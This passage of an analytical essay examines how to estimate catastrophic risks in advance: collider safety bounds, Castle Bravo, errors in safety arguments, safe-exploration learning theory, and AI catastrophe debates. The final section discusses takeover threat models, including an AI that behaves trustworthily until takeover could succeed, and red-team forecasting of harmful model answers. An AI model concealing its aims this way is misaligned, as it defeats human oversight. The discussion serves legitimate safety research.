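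| Supernovae, if destruction takes up to a billion years | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |

The Moon is the same in all three cases, so the 500,000-fold difference between the largest and smallest bounds based on it comes entirely from assumptions about mechanism.

### Kent's objection to the bounds

Both groups at first presented their bounds as enough to show that the experiment was safe. Kent argues that the bounds are too weak for that. Dar and colleagues wrote that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, but their bound allows a 2 × 10⁻⁹ chance of catastrophe a year. Over 500 million years, that allows one expected catastrophe, which corresponds to a 63% chance of destroying the Earth.

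Busza and colleagues made a similar mistake. The bounds in their first version were ten times weaker than those in the table, and they described even a bound of 1 in 10,000 as leaving a comfortable margin of error. After Kent's criticism they withdrew such remarks and declined to say what level of risk would be acceptable. They accepted that some further pessimistic assumptions could invalidate the bounds, but stressed that they found the theoretical arguments compelling by themselves. Kent understood that the US government had approved the experiment partly on the basis of the first version, and Brookhaven's website still linked to that version in April 2003.

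Kent emphasises that an upper bound is different from an estimate. The supernova evidence allows at most 120 expected deaths, and the true number may well be zero. He objects that the groups treated a bound as reassuring without asking how small it needed to be. By comparison with policy on radiation hazards, he calculates that a consistent standard would limit the risk of catastrophe to about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, even if future generations count for nothing. The main bound from supernovae is two million times higher.

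That bound would fail to meet even a limit a thousand times looser than Kent's. The case for RHIC's safety therefore depended mostly on the theoretical arguments that the cosmic-ray evidence was supposed to make unnecessary. Kent says that position may be defensible, but it was not the one presented to the public.

Kent had examined the physics behind the bounds in an earlier paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*. The paper also considers whether positively charged strangelets could do harm if they reached the Sun or an artificial fusion reaction. Kent thought the risk was small, but the example shows how something harmless in one environment can be dangerous in another.

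### Three layers of argument for the LHC

Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano published a long analysis of black holes at the LHC, *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008). Ord and colleagues describe the paper as three arguments, each of which matters only if the previous one fails.

Several different physical theories predict that microscopic black holes decay rapidly. A second argument assumes that they don't decay. A black hole with an electric charge would interact strongly with matter, so one made by a cosmic ray would slow down and stop inside a planet or star. Since planets and stars survive, stable black holes could be dangerous only if they quickly lost their charge. Known physics suggests that a black hole that couldn't evaporate couldn't quickly lose its charge either.

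The third argument covers black holes that are both stable and neutral. Their growth rate would depend on the scale at which the extra dimensions affect gravity. If that scale is below about 20 nanometres, a black hole would need longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet. If the scale is larger, it could grow much faster, but it would also grow fast inside white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even the fast-moving black holes that cosmic rays would make. Those black holes would then destroy such stars at much younger ages than astronomers observe.

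Giddings and Mangano's argument from stars is stronger than the earlier argument from the Moon because they calculate whether the star would stop the black hole. They don't give a probability, and conclude only that there is no significant risk. They therefore avoid presenting a weak numerical bound as an assurance of safety, but they don't answer Kent's question of how confident anyone needs to be.

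A new machine can also exceed the range that an old argument covers. In *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider*, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) repeated the analysis for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's design energy. They recalculated how many black holes it could produce and how many the Earth would trap, and added astrophysical sources that earlier work had not considered.

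### The reaction that Castle Bravo's designers dismissed

On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, on Bikini in the Pacific. Its designers had predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

The bomb's fuel contained two isotopes of lithium. The designers expected lithium-6 to take part in the explosion and lithium-7 to do almost nothing. As Sitaker (2016) explains in *Lithium fission energy*, they assumed that lithium-7 would absorb a neutron and become lithium-8, which takes seconds to decay, too long to matter in a nuclear explosion. But when a fast neutron hits lithium-7, the nucleus breaks up almost instantly into a helium nucleus, another neutron and tritium, which is an excellent fusion fuel. According to Ord, lithium-7 contributed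 more energy than lithium-6, and it later became the standard main ingredient of American hydrogen bombs.

Ord points out that the Bravo designers made a serious mistake even though they had worked on their problem for longer, and knew more about fusion, than the wartime scientists who did the calculation about the atmosphere. He thinks people should have required the chance of such an error to be below 1% before risking the atmosphere, and he doubts that the wartime scientists could have justified that much confidence.

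Comparing LA-602 with Bravo is fair in that both groups could have missed a reaction, but their margins for error differed. The Bravo designers were trying to predict the yield, so an omitted reaction could easily push the result outside their range. LA-602 exaggerated the fusion rate and still found that the first bomb fell short of igniting the atmosphere by many orders of magnitude, so an error as large as Bravo's would not have changed its conclusion.

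People remember Castle Bravo because the prediction failed. The many nuclear tests that went roughly as planned are less famous, so this case shows that such errors happen but not how often.

### When the argument may contain a mistake

The most extreme figure for the LHC comes from a talk in Oxford, where Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). The chance that a physicist has made a mistake is far higher. Ord and colleagues draw attention to this possibility of argument failure, in which an estimate rests on an error in theory, model or calculation.

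Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. A safety report can provide only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if its own reasoning is correct. The overall chance is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the report gives a chance of 10⁻⁹. Its reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is unsound, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. Then

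P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁷

This is about a hundred times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the second term. A smaller figure in the report would barely reduce this estimate, as the table shows for the same 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument fails.

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is unsound | Overall chance if the report says 10⁻⁹ | Overall chance if it says 10⁻⁴⁰ |
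|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 in 100 million | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹¹ |

Ord and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, uncertainty about an argument could lower a risk estimate as well as raise it. But when the stated risk is already close to zero, almost any alternative value is higher, so the uncertainty tends to raise the estimate. The correction is unimportant for ordinary risks, where a possible error might raise a 10% estimate only to 10.001%.

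The formula also applies to the paper that uses it. In the paper's example, both unknown probabilities are 1 in 1,000, which raises a report's estimate from 10⁻⁹ to about 10⁻⁶. A reader who is 90% sure that this method is wrong, and that one should simply believe the report, would still arrive at about 10⁻⁷.

### How often are scientific arguments wrong?

To estimate P(not A), Ord and colleagues look at three places where an argument can fail. The background theory may be inadequate, as when Lord Kelvin calculated from its loss of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody then knew that radioactive decay keeps the Earth warm. The theory may be right but the model built from it too narrow, as with Castle Bravo. Or the calculation may contain a slip, like the mix-up between metric and imperial units that cost NASA a Mars probe in 1999. The argument is sound only if it passes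 on all three:

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct)

Their evidence on error rates comes from many fields:

| What was checked | How often it was wrong |
|---|---|
| Biomedical papers, by raw retraction rate | 0.006% |
| The same, if every journal received the scrutiny of the top ones | 0.1–1% |
| Drug doses in hospitals | 1–2% |
| Statistical results in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* | 11% |
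| Spreadsheets in real-world use | 88% |

The range is wide because the rows measure different things. An error in a spreadsheet or a rounded statistic may not change a paper's conclusion. Journals usually retract a paper only for a serious flaw, but many serious flaws never lead to a retraction, so Ord and colleagues treat the retraction rate as a lower bound. Physicists may also make fewer mistakes than biomedical researchers. Given this evidence, 1 in 1,000 is a reasonable guess, but it isn't a measured failure rate for safety arguments in physics.

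An argument with more steps is also more likely to contain an error. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in Dar and colleagues' reasoning about strangelets. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing one, which is more than a million times the yearly risk the argument was meant to bound.

The collider papers provide more direct evidence, though the sample is tiny. Kent showed that both early analyses misdescribed what their bounds implied. Ord and colleagues add that the safety case for RHIC ignored observer selection until Tegmark and Bostrom corrected it, after the collider had run for five years. If Thomas is right that survival counts as evidence, the correction was the mistake, but either way experts published an error about the risk of destroying the Earth. None of these errors showed that the collider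 was dangerous.

### Lowering the floor

The overall risk is at least P(X | not A) × P(not A), however small a risk the safety report calculates. A second, independent argument can reduce this lower bound. Suppose two arguments each give a risk of 10⁻⁹, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsound. If they fail independently, the chance that both are unsound is 1 in a million. If the chance of catastrophe when both fail is still 1 in 10,000, the lower bound falls from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻¹⁰.

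Two arguments can fail for the same reason. If 5% of each argument's failures came from a mistake that also undermined the other, both would fail in about one in 20,000 cases, and the floor would drop only to about 5 × 10⁻⁹. Calculations by two different teams protect against arithmetic errors, but not against a false theory that both teams accept. Giddings and Mangano's three arguments are less likely to fail together because they use different parts of physics, though all three rely on current theories of matter and gravity.

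Assigning people to argue against a risk assessment can help find mistakes that the assessors share. Ord and colleagues recommend that one team assess the risk while another tries to show that the danger is real, and that the two then criticise each other's work. Kent had made a similar proposal for collider safety. If the second team finds no flaw in the assessment, that is some evidence that the assessment is sound, and the evidence is stronger the more likely the team was to find a flaw if there was one.

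P(X | not A), the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument is unsound, is the hardest quantity to estimate because the best available reasoning is assumed to be wrong. Ord and colleagues show how low it would have to be for the LHC if society accepted at most 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people at risk, the total chance of catastrophe would have to stay below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being unsound, P(X | not A) would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without a further argument.

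But a flaw in a safety argument doesn't make a catastrophe likely. A physicist could miscalculate the rate at which stars absorb strangelets even if strangelets don't exist. If the argument fails, the reader has to estimate the risk from whatever else she knows. There is no plausible way for dropping a pencil to destroy the world, and Ord and colleagues say that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so. Strangelets have a proposed mechanism for destroying the world, so their case is less clear.

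A reader who no longer trusts the cosmic-ray argument can estimate the risk from Kent's five conditions. If she gives each of the first three a 10% chance, assuming the ones before it hold, and takes the last two for granted, she gets a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. If she gives each of the three a 1% chance, she gets 1 in a million. If the cosmic-ray argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsound, the overall risk is at least 1 in a million in the first case and 1 in a billion in the second. Two people who accept the same physics and the same error rate can therefore still disagree about the risk by a factor of a thousand.

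## Can a learner find out which actions are fatal without trying them?

The physicists who assessed the risks of bombs and colliders in advance had a great deal of tested theory to work from, but a learner may have none. Suppose it must press one of two unmarked buttons, one of which gives a reward at every press while the other destroys the learner. It has no experience that favours either button, and it can only get some by pressing one.

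*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses a similar example to show that no algorithm can solve this problem in general. Suppose two worlds differ only in which button is fatal. If the learner presses the left button first with probability p, it dies with probability p in one world and 1 − p in the other. Whatever the value of p, one of these is at least one half, so any guarantee of safety must rest on information from another source.

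### Why ordinary guarantees assume that mistakes can be undone

Learning theorists usually judge an algorithm by its regret, which is the total reward of some reference policy, typically the best one, minus the learner's total reward. A good algorithm has sublinear regret, which means its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. For example, a gambler choosing between two slot machines might lose 100 coins to bad choices over 10,000 rounds and 1,000 coins over a million. She is learning, because her average loss falls from 0.01 coins per round to 0.001.

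Kosoy uses "trap" for a state that permanently reduces a learner's reward, no matter what the learner does afterwards. A terminal failure is the extreme case. A learner that fails terminally on the first round loses the full reward on every later round, so its average loss can never fall.

Most guarantees avoid the problem in one of three ways. Some assume that the environment has no traps. Others assume that someone resets the learner at regular intervals. Still others compare the learner only with what it could still have achieved after its earlier mistakes. By that standard, a learner that has already made a fatal mistake counts as performing perfectly, because none of its remaining choices matter.

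Algorithms with such guarantees can be dangerous where the assumptions are false. According to Kosoy, those designed for sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they have to explore. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove that if an agent's performance eventually matches the best still possible, every conceivable event eventually either happens or becomes inaccessible to it, because such an agent must keep trying everything. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated, in the sense that it can no longer destroy itself.

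### Asking a mentor

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), the learner can consult a mentor, such as a human driver who can take over from a robotic vehicle. In each round, the learner sees an input x, which describes its situation, and either chooses an action y or asks for help. If it asks, the mentor shows what she would do in this situation, and the learner does the same.

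The payoff μ(x, y) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet, so the learner's chance of surviving all T rounds is the product of its payoffs. A learner with a payoff of 0.999 in every round has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds. The learner never observes these payoffs, because in real life people see whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was.

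Regret is now the difference between two chances of survival, where πᵐ(x) is the mentor's action for input x:

R = μ₁(x₁, πᵐ(x₁)) × … × μ_T(x_T, πᵐ(x_T)) − μ₁(x₁, y₁) × … × μ_T(x_T, y_T)

Low average regret is not enough when a mistake can be fatal. Suppose a learner's choices add a risk of 1/√T to each of T rounds. The average added risk approaches zero as T grows, but over 10,000 rounds it is 1% per round, and the learner is practically certain to die. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret to approach zero as T grows. The learner can achieve this because it knows T in advance and can be more careful in each round when T is larger. They also require the share of rounds in which the learner asks for help to approach zero, since a learner that always asks has not learned to act by itself.

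To act without asking, the learner must be able to apply old answers to new situations. Plaut and colleagues call the assumption that permits this local generalisation. For some constant L and any two inputs x and x′,

|μ(x, πᵐ(x)) − μ(x, πᵐ(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

The first term is the chance of surviving the round by doing what the mentor would do now. The second is the chance of surviving it by doing what she would do in the other situation. If L is 0.1 and the situations are 0.01 apart, using her action from the other situation changes the chance of surviving by at most 1 in 1,000.

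### A learner that seldom asks

Even with this assumption, asking rarely is not safe in general. Plaut and colleagues prove that for any algorithm whose share of questions approaches zero, the worst-case regret approaches 1. This means that in some environments the learner is almost certain not to survive, although the mentor is certain to. The result holds even if the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the learner knows L and every input in advance.

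The proof divides the line from 0 to 1 into many equal sections. In each section, a coin flip decides which of two actions is perfectly safe. The other action is safe at the edges of the section but becomes slightly dangerous towards the middle. Because both actions are safe at the edges, the perfectly safe action can switch from one section to the next without violating local generalisation. An answer from the mentor in one section therefore gives no information about any other.

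Suppose L is 1 and the learner asks 1,000 times in a million rounds. With about 31,600 sections, it never asks in at least 97% of them and can only guess there. About 484,000 of its guesses are wrong, each with an average risk of about 1 in 126,000, so its chance of survival is roughly 2%. Over 100 million rounds with 10,000 questions, the same construction gives a chance of survival of about 4 in a million.

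The number of sections must be between the number of questions and the number of rounds. If there were fewer sections than questions, the learner could find out everything by asking once in each section. If there were as many sections as rounds, wrong actions would be so mildly dangerous that even a learner who always chose wrongly would have about a 78% chance of survival.

This is a worst case in which the pattern of safe actions is extremely irregular. The theorem shows that local generalisation alone can't guarantee the survival of a learner who seldom asks, not that such a learner would probably die in an ordinary environment.

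### When the mentor's policy is simple enough

The positive theorem rules out such irregular patterns by requiring that the learner know a class of policies that contains the mentor's and is not too flexible. One measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible combination of answers. For example, policies that act only when a reading exceeds some threshold have a VC dimension of 1. The mentor policies in the impossibility proof have one answer per section, so their VC dimension grows without limit as the number of rounds increases.

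Plaut and colleagues' algorithm assumes local generalisation, and its total regret and the share of steps on which it asks for help both approach zero under either of two conditions. If the inputs come from distributions that are not too concentrated on a few points, the policy class needs only a finite VC dimension. If an adversary can choose each input exactly, they require a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter condition that even the threshold policies don't meet.

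The algorithm has two parts. The first, a standard method called Hedge, gives every candidate policy a weight. In a small, randomly chosen share of rounds, it queries the mentor and lowers the weight of every policy that disagrees with her answer. In the other rounds, it picks a policy at random, according to the weights, to propose an action.

The second part checks whether the proposal is familiar by looking for an earlier situation in which this reason led the learner to ask the mentor, who then took the proposed action. If the nearest such situation is too far from the current one, the learner asks again instead of acting.

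Hedge limits how often the learner departs from the mentor's policy, and the familiarity check limits how dangerous each departure can be. With one-dimensional inputs, L equal to 1 and a million rounds, the leading terms of the proof give about 100 departures, each adding at most 1 in 10,000 to the risk, for a total of about 1%. The full bound also contains constants and logarithmic factors, which make the guarantee much weaker over a million rounds.

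The learner still needs local generalisation even when the mentor's policy is very simple. Suppose the mentor takes the same action everywhere except in one of the 31,600 sections, and any departure from her policy is fatal. A learner with 1,000 questions has about a 97% chance of never asking one in that section. About 32 of its million inputs fall there, and the first wrong action is fatal. Plaut and colleagues prove that without local generalisation, regret in such cases again approaches 1.

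The assumption therefore supplies much of the knowledge that the learner lacks. In a later paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) discuss spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres on an X-ray. If the risk of cancer jumped at 3 millimetres, measuring distance by size alone would violate the assumption. They reply that a better representation would treat the two spots as dissimilar. But to build one, someone would need to know, or have learned from other data, where the risk jumps. The algorithm needs only the distance to the nearest earlier case, not the whole representation, but a wrong distance can still be fatal.

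### Actions that change what comes later

The 2024 model compares the learner and the mentor on the same sequence of inputs. But in most real tasks, an action changes the situations that follow. The 2025 paper covers such environments, including those where some changes are permanent and nobody resets the learner. It compares the total rewards that the mentor and the learner earn when each runs separately from the same starting point, so a learner that enters a trap on the first round keeps losing reward for as long as the mentor avoids the trap.

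The proof shows that an algorithm that reliably avoids catastrophe also gets nearly as much reward as the mentor. Suppose the learner's mistakes add up to a total chance δ of leaving the mentor's course. With rewards between 0 and 1, the learner loses at most δ per round on average from being in worse situations, and at most δ in total from taking worse actions in the situations it reaches. Its regret over T rounds is therefore at most (T + 1) × δ. If δ is 1%, it loses at most about 100 units of reward over 10,000 rounds. Since δ approaches zero as T grows, so does the average loss per round.

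Here local generalisation must also apply to what happens next. If the learner copies an action the mentor took in a similar situation, the probabilities of the next state must be close to those the mentor's own choice in the current situation would have produced.

Over T rounds, both regret and the number of questions grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The table gives this term for a million rounds, leaving out constants and logarithms.

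| Dimensions | Growth term for questions | As a share of all rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 3% |
| 5 | 316,000 | 32% |
| 10 | 534,000 | 53% |
| 100 | 934,000 | 93% |

With 100 dimensions, the theorem still guarantees that the share of rounds in which the learner asks a question eventually approaches zero, but a million rounds is far too few for that to help. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that data collected before the learner starts could reduce the number of questions. They also note that the method requires a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody knows how to build.

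### Caution from a Bayesian prior

A learner can start with a list of possible worlds instead of distances between situations. Kosoy assumes a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor, one of which is true. Kosoy also assumes that the advisor never enters a trap and always has at least a small chance of taking the best action.

The algorithm repeatedly samples a hypothesis according to its current probability and follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis not yet discarded. If so, the action must be safe, because the advisor takes only safe actions. Otherwise, the algorithm lets the advisor act and learns from what she does.

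Kosoy proves that the learner's average loss compared with the best policy approaches zero as it plans for a longer future. The learner can therefore do much better than an advisor who mostly chooses at random among safe actions. It needs her only to find out which actions are safe, and can learn from experience which of those work best. But if the learner's list of hypotheses doesn't include the true world, an action may be safe under every remaining hypothesis and still be fatal.

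Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow an infinite list of world-models, again with the true one on it. Their agent keeps the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, such as 95%. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result among those models. It defers to a mentor when she seems likely to do much better, or when every policy has a worst case of zero reward.

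The main safety result concerns events that have never happened. For any such event E, Cohen and Hutter consider a model that matches the true world exactly until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. Nobody can distinguish this model from the truth using a record that doesn't include E. The similar hypothesis of a jump just after the record ends made hazards harder to estimate, but this model protects the agent, because causing E has the worst possible value as long as the agent still considers the model.

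If w is the prior probability of the true model, and c is the prior probability of the altered model divided by w, the chance that the agent never causes E on its own initiative is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c × w)

This holds even if nobody can describe E in advance, as long as the list includes the altered model. If w is 1% and c is 1 in 1,000, the agent must consider models that cover 99.99999% of its belief to keep the chance of causing E below 1%. Letting the mentor choose every action for a period can raise the probability of the true model. But c stays the same no matter how long E goes without happening, so the guarantee depends on the prior, as estimates from failure-free records do.

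The agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and the chance that it asks for help approaches zero. Cohen and Hutter give no limit on how long this takes, and the general version of their agent requires calculations that no computer could carry out. The proof does not apply if the true world is not on the list.

### Spreading out from a safe start

A learner without a mentor may still know one safe way to behave. The 2024 paper by Plaut and colleagues describes two algorithms for such a learner, by Liu and colleagues and by Stradi and colleagues, that are guaranteed to meet safety limits they don't know at first. The guarantees require that the learner starts with a policy that stays within the limits by some margin, that it can measure how close it comes to them, and that someone resets it periodically. If the starting policy is unsafe, the learner may fail before it has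 learned anything.

With a smoothness assumption, a learner can also infer that places near a tested one are safe. Suppose a walker on a frozen lake needs 10 centimetres of ice and assumes that the thickness changes by at most 2 centimetres per metre. If she drills a hole and finds 18 centimetres, she can infer that the ice is safe within 4 metres. She walks 3 metres, finds 14 centimetres, and can go 2 metres further. If her assumption is right, she can explore a large area without ever stepping on ice that might break. But she can't cross thin ice to reach a thick patch beyond it, and she can't safely discover by walking that her assumption is wrong, because she falls through if a current has made the ice much thinner over a single metre.

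Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause developed a method of this type in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016). A Gaussian process is a statistical model that estimates an unknown quantity between measured points, with a margin of error. The learner can treat a state as safe if even the pessimistic end of that margin is acceptable. The margin depends on assumptions about how smoothly the quantity varies.

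Local generalisation is also a smoothness assumption, but it concerns the mentor's actions, and the learner never has to measure the danger. The walker needs a quantity that changes gradually before disaster and can be measured while she is still safe. The Shuttle officials had such a quantity, the depth of O-ring erosion, but they had no justified limit on how much it could change from one flight to the next.

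### How caution preserves mistakes

A learner that avoids whatever looks dangerous will also avoid some harmless things, and then has no way to discover the mistake. Jerker Denrell and James March call this the hot stove effect. A cat burned by a hot stove may avoid cold ones too, so it never learns that they are safe.

Suppose a meal at a new restaurant is equally likely to be worth 3 points or −1, for an average of 1, and eating at home is worth 0. A diner keeps going back unless her average so far falls below zero. Half of diners have a bad first meal and never return. About 4% more give up later, so 54% abandon a restaurant that is better than eating at home. Their low opinion of it lasts because they collect no more evidence. Diners who start with too high an opinion keep eating there, and further meals correct that opinion.

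The learner here underrates an option it has abandoned because it sees too few of that option's successes. This is the opposite of the error in Denrell's paper on surviving firms, where managers overrated risky practices because they saw too few of the cases in which those practices failed.

A learner without outside help can't correct its mistakes about which actions are fatal. It never tries a safe action that it thinks is fatal, and it finds out that a supposedly safe action is fatal only by dying. Plaut and colleagues hope that learners without a mentor could learn caution from milder harm, as people do after food poisoning, but the hot stove effect means that some of this caution will be misplaced.

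A mentor can correct some of an agent's unnecessary caution. Cohen and Hutter gave their agent a mentor because pessimism discourages exploration. When the mentor safely does something that the agent feared, the agent sees the result and can revise its models. But they prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never take an action that the mentor would never take, even a harmless one.

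### Where the mentor's knowledge comes from

All the results with a mentor assume she already has the necessary knowledge. Kosoy observes that people have the prior knowledge needed for any task a person can do, and the problem is to transfer it to the algorithm. That is true of driving or surgery, but somebody had to acquire the knowledge first.

People have often learned which actions are fatal from other people's deaths. A forager knows which mushrooms are deadly because others ate them and the rest of the group survived to remember it, much as an insurer keeps records of lost ships. A mentor with such knowledge can pass on information that no learner could safely collect alone.

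In other cases, a mentor may know only that she has survived her own habits so far. If she has followed a routine 1,000 times without disaster, the risk could still be 0.3% each time, by the rule of three. If a learner chose her as a mentor because she survived, her record is even weaker evidence that the routine is safe, unless the learner also knows what happened to other people with the same habits.

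The 2024 model measures regret against the mentor's own chance of survival, so if the mentor has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, a learner with zero regret has the same chance. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application altogether.

It also matters whether the mentor acts or only supervises. Cohen and Hutter point out that she might fail to recognise a dangerous sequence of actions chosen by someone else, even if she would never choose one herself. Her habits can keep her safe without her knowing why, but they don't enable her to judge a plan nobody has tried.

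If a failure would end the only process of its kind, such as human civilisation, no mentor can have learned from earlier cases. People can still copy their predecessors, but that limits them to what their predecessors had occasion to do. Following precedent would have ruled out the first atomic test, so the argument that it was safe had to come from physics.

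## Can the chance of an AI catastrophe be estimated before one happens?

Nobody has yet built an AI system that surpasses people at almost everything, so the first people to try can't learn from anyone who has done it. Some researchers fear that such a system could kill everyone if its aims conflicted with human survival. Whether anyone can estimate the chance of that in advance depends partly on how much people can learn about stronger systems by studying weaker ones.

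### The first dangerous try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that engineers can test their methods only on systems too weak to do irreversible harm, and that the methods must then work the first time on a system that could kill everyone. Yudkowsky had already written in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu criticise the 2025 book in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) but consider it the closest thing to a canonical case for AI doom.

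In a 2026 post, *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky gives the example of Mars Observer, a space probe that cost $813 million. It flew for 330 days and went silent three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked through a valve during the flight, built up in the feed lines and exploded when the engine restarted. Nobody could retrieve the probe to fix the valve.

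Sometimes people do foresee the failure. According to a commenter on *Irretrievability*, at least two people had calculated, in classified reports, how a Chernobyl-type reactor could explode under the conditions in which one later did. Operators had instructions in their manuals to avoid those conditions, but the control room didn't display the quantity they needed to watch, which a computer in another building had to calculate.

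Other commenters quote earlier replies to Yudkowsky. Paul Christiano expects people to learn a lot from experiments and trial and error about alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the aims we intend. Sam Marks suggests that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give researchers some chances to improve their methods. Joe Carlsmith notes that people can still learn from failures that don't kill everyone, and might catch AI systems trying to take over.

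Yudkowsky accepts that people can learn all sorts of things from weaker AI systems. One of his defenders says the dispute is about whether they will learn enough. Similarly, saying that selling paintings brings in money doesn't answer whether this month's sales will cover the rent.

Gradual progress doesn't settle this either. A comment on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* describes the gap as one between failures people can observe and a failure that kills the observer. Crossing that gap in small steps still requires generalising from one side to the other. Gradual progress helps only if the system's behaviour also changes gradually, as the ice did for the walker who drilled holes. It might not, because an AI system that wanted to take over would have little reason to try while it was sure to fail, and could behave just like a trustworthy one until it had a chance of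 succeeding.

Suppose engineers have tested a method so well that its chance of failure is 1% if the dangerous system resembles the tested ones in every relevant way. If it doesn't, they put the chance of failure at 50%. With s as the probability that the systems are alike in this sense,

P(failure) = s × 0.01 + (1 − s) × 0.5

If s is 90%, the estimated risk is 5.9%, and if s is 10%, it is 45%. As with the formula for argument failure, more testing can reduce the first term but not the second. Even if testing reduced the first term to zero, the engineers would have to be more than 98% sure of the resemblance to estimate the risk at below 1%.

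High confidence in disaster requires an equally strong assumption. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* attributes to Yudkowsky the view that AI takeover is more than 98% likely, and argues that his case doesn't support that much confidence. For the formula to give a probability that high, s would have to be below about 2%, even if failure were certain whenever the systems differed.

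The lack of a second chance doesn't establish how likely an AI catastrophe is. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post points out that attack and defence in a war both get only one attempt, and one of them often succeeds. France's Maginot Line failed its only test, but the German plan to defeat it also had only one chance and worked. Another commenter thinks the disagreement is quantitative, about how much transfers from weaker systems to stronger ones, and that Yudkowsky's historical analogies can't settle it.

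### Forecasting from a small test

Many failures of today's AI systems are safe to observe in a test. A developer can ask a language model for dangerous instructions thousands of times and count how often it complies, without anybody acting on the answers. The main difficulty is then that failures can be rare. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) notes that a behaviour with a probability of one in a million may still occur thousands of times a day, because people use these models so much. By the rule of three, a developer would need 3 million queries without a failure to show that the rate is below one in a million.

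In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at the AI company Anthropic, try to forecast such behaviour from far fewer queries. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse the same query 9,999 times and give a harmful answer once. The researchers call the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. It is more informative than a single refusal because it shows how close the query came to producing a harmful answer.

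Their procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a set of test queries from the same source as the future ones, and measure the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p).
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of queries above it.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n and convert the score back into a probability. This is the forecast for the worst of n queries.

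Extreme-value statistics gives a reason to expect the line to be roughly straight at the high end. Suppose the elicitation probability is 1 in 1,000,000 for the worst query in 100, and 1 in 10,000 for the worst in 1,000. Extending the line through these two points gives a forecast of about 1 in 460 for the worst query in 10,000, and about 1 in 60 for the worst in 100,000. The forecast is sensitive to small errors in the test. If the second measurement had been about 1 in 30,000, the forecast for the worst query in 100,000 would have been about 1 in 310.

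Jones and colleagues tested the method by having a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000 others, then compared each forecast with the true value. Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The share was 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000.

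The average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Given the 72%, the remaining forecasts must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. These large ratios mostly involve tiny probabilities, and the average difference between forecast and truth was less than two percentage points. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250 on average. It also underestimated the worst query 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method.

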